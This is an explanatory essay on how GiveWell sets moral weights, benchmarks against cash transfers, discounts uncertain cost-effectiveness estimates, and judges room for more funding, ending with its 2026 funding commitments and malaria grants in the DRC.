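A moral weight is the number of units GiveWell assigns to an outcome, and it can't be measured in a trial. In 2008 GiveWell preferred to leave such judgments to donors, but by 2017 it was asking its staff to choose their own weights and combining the results. GiveWell (2025) gives the values from early 2019 as 48 for averting a child's death and 85 for averting an adult's. But staff knew little about the lives of the people affected, and the weights changed as employees joined and left.

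GiveWell therefore paid IDinsight to survey people on low incomes. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes the survey, which covered 1,820 people in Ghana and Kenya in 2018 and 2019. Interviewers asked them how they valued a lower risk of death, and whether they preferred a program that saved lives in their community or one that gave cash to more people. Respondents put more weight on averting deaths than GiveWell's staff had, and they valued young children's lives above adults'. GiveWell set the weights for both age groups at 100. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths at different ages, and adjusted the weights to 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a 40-year-old and 12 for someone over 80.

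The survey supports the direction of the change better than it supports the number 100. IDinsight tried improved methods in Kenya and India in 2025, and its *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that the Kenyan results were much like those of 2019. About a quarter of respondents said that no number of people receiving cash would make them give up saving one more child. Researchers can't average in that answer without first deciding whether it reflects a firm moral conviction or a refusal to accept the question. GiveWell arrived at 100 by combining the survey with its other work, and says it doesn't consider its current approach satisfactory.

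The weights affect some rankings more than others. Deaths averted make up about 80% of the modeled benefits in Ituri, so halving their weight would lower the campaign from 16x to about 10x, which is still about three times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash program. With the same change, some programs that raise incomes and now fall just below GiveWell's funding bar would pass it. GiveWell has decided to fund income programs that would look good enough to a donor who values income gains twice as much as it does. In those analyses, it counts a life saved as about 50 units instead of 100. This gives some weight to the views of people who disagree with GiveWell, including some of its own staff, but it also means that two grants with the same multiple may not do the same amount of good under either set of values.

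A more radical proposal is to measure all outcomes by how people feel about their lives. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) uses the wellbeing-adjusted life-year, or WELLBY, to value both a doubling of consumption and a child's life. One WELLBY is usually a one-point gain on a 0-to-10 life-satisfaction scale for one person for one year. The advantage of this measure is that it uses people's own reports instead of other people's guesses about how much money or health matters to them. It can also pick up depression, grief and stigma, which GiveWell's main weights can miss.

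WELLBYs don't by themselves determine how much saving a life is worth, though. Suppose a child would live another 60 years with a life satisfaction of 5. If 0 is the point at which life is no better than death, saving the child is worth 300 WELLBYs, but if that point is 4, it is worth only 60. In 2023 GiveWell used WELLBYs to compare StrongMinds, which provides psychotherapy, with one of its life-saving Top Charities. It concluded that StrongMinds was less cost-effective, but that subjective wellbeing deserved more study.

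### GiveDirectly and the moving yardstick

For years, GiveWell used GiveDirectly's main program as its benchmark. The program gives about $1,000, with no conditions, to each household in poor villages in Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda. The benchmark was appealing because any other program ought to do more good than giving people the money to buy what they need most.

GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) raised the program's estimated cost-effectiveness to between three and four times its old value. GiveWell hadn't formally reviewed the evidence since 2019, though the program had not changed. The table shows how the estimate grew as staff added each change.

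| Change, added in order | Kenya | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Old estimate | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Benefits to people who got no cash | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Fewer child deaths | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Recipients poorer than assumed | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Longer-lasting gains | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Other benefits | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The largest change came from an experiment by Egger and colleagues that gave cash to 10,500 households in western Kenya between 2014 and 2017. Recipients spent money at local businesses, whose owners spent it again, and each dollar produced about $2.50 of economic activity while prices rose only 0.1%. GiveWell had previously assumed that neighbors ended up slightly worse off. It now thinks their gains are 60% to 70% as large as the recipients'.

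Taken at face value, the experiment implies that neighbors gained about 180% as much as recipients, according to GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024). GiveWell discounted this figure because it was imprecise and four earlier studies of GiveDirectly had found either no such benefit or slight harm. It also expected smaller effects in remote places, where local businesses may be less able to meet new demand without raising prices. GiveDirectly objected that the researchers predict larger effects in remote areas. It also pointed to unpublished results showing that recipients were still spending 12% more than other households after five to seven years, about three times the increase GiveWell assumes for year seven. GiveWell gave both points little weight but said it would probably change its estimate if the long-term results passed peer review.

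The finding on child deaths was more striking but mattered less. Early results suggested that the cash cut deaths among children under five by 46%. GiveWell halved this to 23%, mainly because nobody had yet scrutinized the study or could explain such a large effect. But even a 46% cut would not make cash a cheap way to save lives. One million dollars reaches about 830 households with some 470 young children, of whom about 23 would otherwise die. A 46% cut would prevent about 10 of those deaths, at a cost of about $100,000 each.

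GiveWell kept its old benchmark for a year rather than raising it to match, then in November 2025 adopted a fixed benchmark with no link to GiveDirectly. The new benchmark is the cost of doubling the consumption of someone who lives on $2.15 a day, at 2017 prices adjusted for the local cost of living. It doesn't count better health or benefits to neighbors. A reader had suggested a constant "cash value" like this in a comment on the 2024 announcement. GiveWell says it chose the method partly because the result was close to the old value, which keeps past and present estimates comparable.

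Keeping the old value did not harm GiveWell's choice of grants, because a higher benchmark would have divided every multiple by the same number, and GiveWell could have lowered its funding bar to match. But the old value was misleading as a description of cash transfers. GiveWell's page on its December 2024 net grant still describes it as about 14 times as cost-effective as unconditional cash transfers, although GiveWell had raised its estimate for GiveDirectly the month before. The figure would have been about 4 if measured against GiveDirectly's actual program. Renaming the benchmark has mostly fixed this, but the benchmark is low even by its own definition. In Rwanda, the recipients' added consumption alone comes to 1.7x, largely because they live on about $1.46 a day rather than $2.15.

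A fixed benchmark also doesn't ensure that GiveWell treats programs alike. GiveWell counts benefits to neighbors for GiveDirectly but, as of 2024, had not worked out whether to count them for the income gains from health programs. A staff member told the same reader that the benefits to neighbors were probably smaller for health programs, because their income gains are spread out over time and place, while GiveDirectly gives money to whole villages at once. If so, leaving them out makes nets look slightly less cost-effective than they are.

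GiveDirectly is now close enough to the bar that GiveWell's discounts could determine whether it qualifies. GiveWell estimated that accepting either the full effect on neighbors or the long-term results would raise the program to between 4x and 6x, and the bar is now 6x. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly* (2026) reports best guesses for the three variations that GiveDirectly is testing, which range from 4x to 6x for GiveWell and from 6x to 8x for GiveDirectly.

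### How literally to take the numbers

In 2011, the year of the deworming errors, Karnofsky argued in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* that a rough estimate should count for less than a careful one, even if it is just as likely to be too low as too high. A donor should start from what programs of that kind usually achieve and move toward the new estimate only as far as its reliability warrants. In the simplest version:

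adjusted estimate = usual result + *w* × (new estimate − usual result)

Here *w* is the variance among programs divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimate's error. Suppose programs usually score 2x, with a standard deviation of 3. A rough estimate of 20x with a standard error of 9 has a *w* of 0.1 and shrinks to 3.8x. A careful estimate of 10x with a standard error of 3 has a *w* of 0.5 and shrinks to 6x. The second program is the better choice, though its original score was half as high. It is hard to know what programs usually score. GiveWell applies this reasoning to particular inputs, discounting the income gains from deworming most heavily, and relies on judgment for the final figure.

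In 2022 the researcher Noah Haber raised a related problem, often called the optimizer's curse. A funder that picks the highest of many uncertain estimates will tend to pick ones that are too high. If ten programs are all truly worth 8x and estimates of them have a typical error of 3x, the highest estimate will on average be about 12.6x, even if the funder has made no mistakes. A funding bar has the same effect, because programs are more likely to clear it when their estimates are too high.

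GiveWell published a plan for handling uncertainty in December 2023, and its grant pages now include ranges like those for Ituri. The ranges show which inputs matter most, but they don't correct for the optimizer's curse. Discounting each estimate toward a sensible starting point would correct for it, but GiveWell does this only in part. If its estimates were generally inflated, the results in its lookbacks should be below forecast on average. The first two lookbacks, one above forecast and one below, are too few to tell.

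For the $276 million DRC grant, GiveWell's best guess was 16x, with a 25th percentile of 5.4x and a 75th percentile of 20.8x. That implies a slightly more than one in four chance that the grant falls below the bar of 6x. GiveWell said it was comfortable with this. A funder that wants to do the most good on average can reasonably accept that risk, provided the best guess isn't too high.

GiveWell also gives little weight to small differences between estimates. Around 2017, it looked for gaps of two to three times or more before treating one charity as better than another. Many specific criticisms of its models would change the estimates by less than that. Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* (2023) proposed several changes to the nets model that together cut the estimated effects by 29%. A cut of that size would lower Ituri's estimate from 16x to about 11x. But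 by the same standard, GiveWell can't be confident that a program at its 6x bar is better than GiveDirectly's at 3x to 4x.

An outside reviewer who writes as Froolow listed possible errors in GiveWell's spreadsheets. Andrew, a GiveWell staff member, replied that each was either not an error or too minor to change a grant. He accepted the broader criticism that the models were hard to follow and said GiveWell was working on their structure.

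GiveWell's own staff found more serious problems in 2023, when they red-teamed the four Top Charities, looking for flaws in the case for each. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (Clark, 2025) reports 4 mistakes and 10 areas that needed more work. GiveWell expected that, in 2024, fixing these would lead it to make $5 million to $40 million of grants it would otherwise have passed over, and to drop a similar amount it would otherwise have made, out of about $325 million. The upper estimate is about an eighth of that total. GiveWell has since red-teamed its grants for iron programs, and by December 2025 it was also using AI to look for weaknesses in its research.

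## How does GiveWell decide how much more money a program can use?

A program's room for more funding is the extra money it could use well, beyond what it would receive anyway. A donation may go unspent for years or replace money another funder would have given, so GiveWell tries to work out what each donation would change.

### When money isn't the limit

Smile Train, a charity that pays for cleft lip and palate surgery, used charts implying that each $250 donated bought one more operation. GiveWell's *Smile Train* (2009) put the total expense per surgery well above $250 and found that less than half of the charity's spending went directly to surgeries. Some countries also had too few surgeons, and GiveWell cited a news story in which Smile Train's president conceded this about Somalia and Haiti. Smile Train had also wanted to make unrestricted grants to Operation Smile, a rival it had harshly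 criticized. GiveWell found this hard to explain unless Smile Train's own core program could not use more money.

Earmarking a gift for a program doesn't guarantee that the program will grow. Suppose a charity plans to spend $10 million of its own money on surgery, and a donor gives it $1 million for surgery alone. The charity can use the gift for operations it had already planned and spend $1 million of its own money on something else. Its accounts will truthfully show that the gift paid for surgery, although the number of operations hasn't changed. GiveWell therefore judged whole organizations in its early years, and generally examined activities that made up more than half of a charity's budget.

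GiveWell's *Some simple ways to check "room for more funding"* describes other early checks. Staff looked at whether a charity's spending was growing and whether its reserves were so large that it might be unable to use more money. In GiveWell's first year, they also asked applicants what they could do with significantly more funding. The answers were mostly unhelpful because charities tend to tell funders what they think funders want to hear.

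In late 2009 GiveWell began to use scenario analysis, in which a charity describes what it would do at several levels of income. VillageReach had tested its vaccine delivery program in one province of Mozambique and wanted to expand to others. GiveWell could compare what VillageReach would do with the income it expected to what it would do with more, and credit the difference to additional donations. VillageReach lost first place in GiveWell's rankings in 2011, once it had enough money for its next stage.

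The Against Malaria Foundation reached a similar limit in 2013. It buys nets, but it needs a government and local partners to distribute them and to accept its monitoring requirements. Talks about several large distributions had ended without agreement, while GiveWell's donors kept sending money. GiveWell still thought well of nets and of the charity, but suspended its recommendation until the charity had committed most of the money it held. By late 2014 the charity had agreed to large new distributions, and GiveWell restored the recommendation.

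### Funding gaps and the funding bar

Starting in 2015, GiveWell ranked individual funding gaps instead of whole charities, since a charity's first million dollars may do more good than its tenth. A funding gap is the amount a charity can use effectively minus what GiveWell expects it to receive from others. GiveWell excludes money that its own recommendation would bring in from that expected amount, because otherwise recommending a charity would make its gap disappear.

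These are some of the gaps in GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019):

| Use of the money | Size of gap | Multiple of cash | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria Consortium: seasonal malaria medicine in four countries | $36 million | 17x | High |
| Against Malaria Foundation: nets in its current countries | $36 million | 17x | High |
| Against Malaria Foundation: countries not yet identified | Tens of millions | 17x | Lower |
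| Deworm the World: India | $1.7 million | 100x | Lower |
| GiveDirectly: cash transfers | Over $450 million | 1x | Lower |

Deworming in India had by far the highest cost-effectiveness multiple, but Deworm the World already held enough in reserve to cover the funding gap, so a donation was unlikely to change its plans in the next year.

Room for more funding also depends on the funding bar, the lowest multiple of the benchmark at which GiveWell will normally make a grant. GiveWell (2021) defines its total room for more funding as the sum of the opportunities it has found that meet the bar. A hypothetical program might have a funding gap of $30 million. The first $10 million would go to the districts with the most malaria and be 14 times as cost-effective as the benchmark. The next $10 million would be 9 times as cost-effective, and the last $10 million 6.5 times.

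| Funding bar | Parts that clear it | Room for more funding |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 14x | $10 million |
| 8x | 14x and 9x | $20 million |
| 6x | 14x, 9x and 6.5x | $30 million |

With a 6x bar, the whole $30 million averages about 9.8x, but the last dollar achieves only 6.5x. GiveWell tries to set its bar at a level where it can fund everything it finds above that level, as its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains. If it succeeds, a donor's extra dollar pays for something close to the bar, even though most of GiveWell's grants are well above it.

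### Funging and leverage

GiveWell uses the word "funging", from "fungibility", for crowding out money that would have come from other sources. Suppose a 10x grant has a 30% chance of replacing another funder's money, which would then do 3x elsewhere. In that case, the donor has in effect paid for the 3x program, so the grant is worth:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9

The grant now falls just short of an 8x bar. The loss from funging depends on how the other funder uses the freed money. If that money also achieved 10x, nothing would be lost, and if it did no good, the grant would be worth 7x.

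Leverage helps when a grant draws in money that other funders would have spent less well. If a $10 million grant at 10x persuades a government to move $2 million into the program from uses worth 3x, the gain of 7x on that $2 million adds 1.4x to the value of the grant. GiveWell also has to account for cases where the program draws government money away from something better.

Nobody can observe what a funder would have done otherwise. GiveWell (2022) calls its adjustments for leverage and funging rough best guesses. They were 1% and 4% for the nets in Ituri, but they can be much larger where a big funder is already active.

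### How the bar has moved

In 2021 GiveWell expected to have $560 million available and to find good uses for $450 million. It planned to hold the remaining $110 million, all of it from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), for later years. Its bar for funding was 8x, but it set aside up to $100 million for programs between 5x and 8x. GiveDirectly could have used the surplus, but GiveWell expected to find much better programs soon. It calculated that even if giving opportunities became 10% worse every year, a 5x opportunity would take over 15 years to fall to 1x.

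By July 2022 the surplus had become a shortage. GiveWell thought it could find about $750 million of grants at 6x or better that year, but expected to receive only $500 million to $600 million. Financial markets had fallen, and Open Philanthropy had cut its planned contribution from $500 million to $350 million. GiveWell also disclosed that it had held over substantially less than $110 million, because its projections of income and spending had been imprecise. It planned to raise its bar from about 6x to 10x and to pause investigations of programs clearly below that level.

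A 7x program could therefore have qualified in January and failed in July, even if the program had not changed. When a reader asked why the new bar was 10x, a staff member conceded that GiveWell's choices had been somewhat arbitrary. She suggested that it might work better to set a higher, firmer bar and use savings to smooth out good and bad years. GiveWell has since lowered the bar twice. It was 8x in November 2025 (GiveWell, 2025), and GiveWell reduced it to 6x in May 2026 because it expected more funding. GiveWell estimated that the second cut might add about $90 million in grants in 2026.

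### The commitments of 2026

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving, which works with the foundation Good Ventures, promised $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. Seven months later it raised this to $1 billion, mainly because it now expects far more money for global health in future, from Good Ventures and others, according to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). It wants to spend sooner, while saving a life costs less than it will later, and to give charities time to grow. It also expects that advanced AI, if the world handles it safely, could reduce the need for such aid later. Much of the expected money depends on very volatile assets and may never arrive.

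The announcement warned donors that an extra dollar to GiveWell would do less good than in the past couple of years. Coefficient Giving had halved its bar for global health, to a level it equates with about 4.5x on GiveWell's scale. It wants the two bars to match, because if they differ, it can do more good by moving money to the funder with the higher bar. GiveWell's bar may therefore fall further, but it probably won't fall far below 4x for some time, because GiveDirectly's cash program, at 3x to 4x, could absorb a lot of money.

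Coefficient Giving had described the $1 billion as a "one-off surge", but on November 30 it committed another $3.5 billion: $1.5 billion for GiveWell's general grantmaking in 2027, and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) expects the extra money to lower the value of the next dollar without closing GiveWell's funding gap. GiveWell estimates that over six years it could use at least $9 billion for malaria and over $20 billion for other programs. It hopes to raise at least another $7 billion soon.

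Those estimates are hard to reconcile with a bar set low enough to use all the money available. If GiveWell has many more 6x programs than it can fund, the bar should rise, as it did in 2022. If it hasn't yet investigated most of them, some will turn out to be worse than they look.

#### Nets in the DRC

Coefficient Giving paid $212 million of the $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and GiveWell paid the rest. Without the grant, GiveWell expected about 16 of the country's 26 provinces to have no net campaign between 2027 and 2029. One reason is that the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programs, limits any single country to 10% of its malaria money, according to GiveWell.

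The grant described in GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as additional. GiveWell says the Global Fund would otherwise have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets, and now expects it to spend the same amount on delivery alone. Each additional net therefore costs about $6, twice what it would cost if all 92 million were counted.

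GiveWell will supply about two-thirds of the money for these campaigns, up from 36% in the previous round, and it worries that other funders may cut back. A 16x grant would stay above the 6x bar unless the chance that it replaced other funders' money exceeded about 77%, assuming that money achieved 3x elsewhere. The last dollars have less margin because the larger grant reached provinces closer to the bar. The country's malaria program must also coordinate 31 campaigns, up from 21 in the previous round. GiveWell made the second campaigns in five provinces conditional on its partners' agreement, partly because it feared overloading the partners.

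#### The Malaria Impact Accelerator

Part of the new malaria money will go through the Malaria Impact Accelerator, a partnership between GiveWell and the Global Fund. According to Reid, it will serve a smaller group of countries with high malaria burdens and support only programs that meet GiveWell's bar. Global Fund (2026) announced a first round of nearly $55 million, which its board expects to approve in mid-December. GiveWell has also promised up to $214 million for malaria vaccines through Gavi (2026), the international vaccine alliance.

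The Accelerator raises the Smile Train problem on a larger scale. GiveWell can insist that its money goes to malaria in particular countries, but the Global Fund has other money to divide among countries and diseases. If the Global Fund moved some of that money away from the countries GiveWell was supporting, GiveWell would in effect be paying for whatever the Global Fund spent it on instead. The next dollar is worth most if the Global Fund maintains its malaria spending in those countries.

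#### The Against Malaria Foundation's $4 billion to $5 billion

Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) estimates that the charity could use $4 billion to $5 billion between 2030 and 2035, mostly for nets, and prevent more than 600,000 deaths. That is a remarkable claim from a charity that couldn't place its donations in 2013. It had about 18 staff in 2026, though it was hiring, and over the previous three years it had funded and, with partners, delivered more than 100 million nets. But the charity's estimate of its own capacity is not a funding gap in GiveWell's sense, and GiveWell would still have to check the plans country by country.

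The charity's figures imply a cost of up to about $6,700 to $8,300 per death prevented, compared with about $4,100 for the DRC grant. The two estimates use different methods, but it makes sense that nets would do less good per dollar as campaigns spread beyond the places with the most malaria. The money may also go unspent for some time, because the charity prefers to have funds in hand about three years before a distribution. Lewars (2026) argues in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* that the DRC grant matters to other donors only if they mind their money sitting uncommitted or want it used quickly.

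It has also become harder to estimate how much the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) would receive anyway. AMF's *Coefficient Giving supports AMF with significant gift* reports that Coefficient Giving will donate to AMF any shares it acquires by investing in AI and biosecurity companies. The shares could be worth a great deal or nothing, and may produce no cash for years.

### Would a large donor have filled the gap?

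The philosopher Mark Budolfson and the economist Dean Spears argued in 2019 that a small gift to a highly rated charity may achieve nothing. For a charity that hands out nets, the effect of a gift is the good done by each net multiplied by the number of extra nets handed out because of the gift. If a large donor plans to top up the charity to a fixed target, that number is zero, because a $100 gift lowers the large donor's payment by $100.

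In 2021 GiveWell told donors that new gifts to its top charities, apart from GiveDirectly, would replace money Open Philanthropy would otherwise have given that year. This would be true even if donors gave directly to a charity without telling GiveWell. But Open Philanthropy had made a binding commitment to spend what it saved on GiveWell's later recommendations, so a donor's gift would in effect fund one of those.

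This reply works if the large donor spends the freed money on something the small donor also values. It doesn't justify crediting the gift with the average result of GiveWell's grants. If the freed money goes to programs near the two funders' bars, the gift is worth about 4.5x to 6x. The Ituri campaign was 16x, at $3,800 per young child's death averted, so a similar program at 6x would cost about $10,000 per death averted. Coefficient Giving has now fixed its contributions for 2027 in advance, which makes small gifts less likely to displace its money that year. Small gifts could still influence what it commits later.

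### Gaps left open

Other critics have objected that GiveWell and its largest funder, Good Ventures, left funding gaps open that they could have filled. In 2017, the writer Benjamin Hoffman asked, in effect, why a foundation with billions of dollars would leave some of the funding to people with far less if it believed that a few thousand dollars would save a life. GiveWell and Good Ventures had already replied to such concerns that filling every gap might discourage other donors, and that some of the money might do more good later.

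The second reply has a mixed record. Money held over from 2021 could go to 10x programs in 2022 instead of the 5x to 8x programs that GiveWell had passed over, so a short wait did more good. That was partly luck, because a fall in the markets had made money scarcer. By May 2026 the bar had dropped to 6x, below its 2021 level, so a dollar held until then would have done less good at the margin than one spent in 2021. Coefficient Giving's modeling supports spreading money over time to fund each year's best opportunities, which can justify saving in one year and spending rapidly in another. But whether to save or spend depends on forecasts of future wealth, which have changed sharply within months.

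If GiveWell's estimate of $29 billion in uses over six years is even close to right, Coefficient Giving can't fill every gap now. The complaint applies better to how quickly GiveWell gives money away. In the year to January 2026, GiveWell raised $616 million and directed $427 million, though some of the difference may have been meant for later years. It has promised to send donors elsewhere if it can no longer use their money well. In 2021, when it had more than it could spend on programs that met its cost-effectiveness bar, it disclosed the surplus and listed reasons to give elsewhere, but still recommended its own fund to donors who wanted the most impact.
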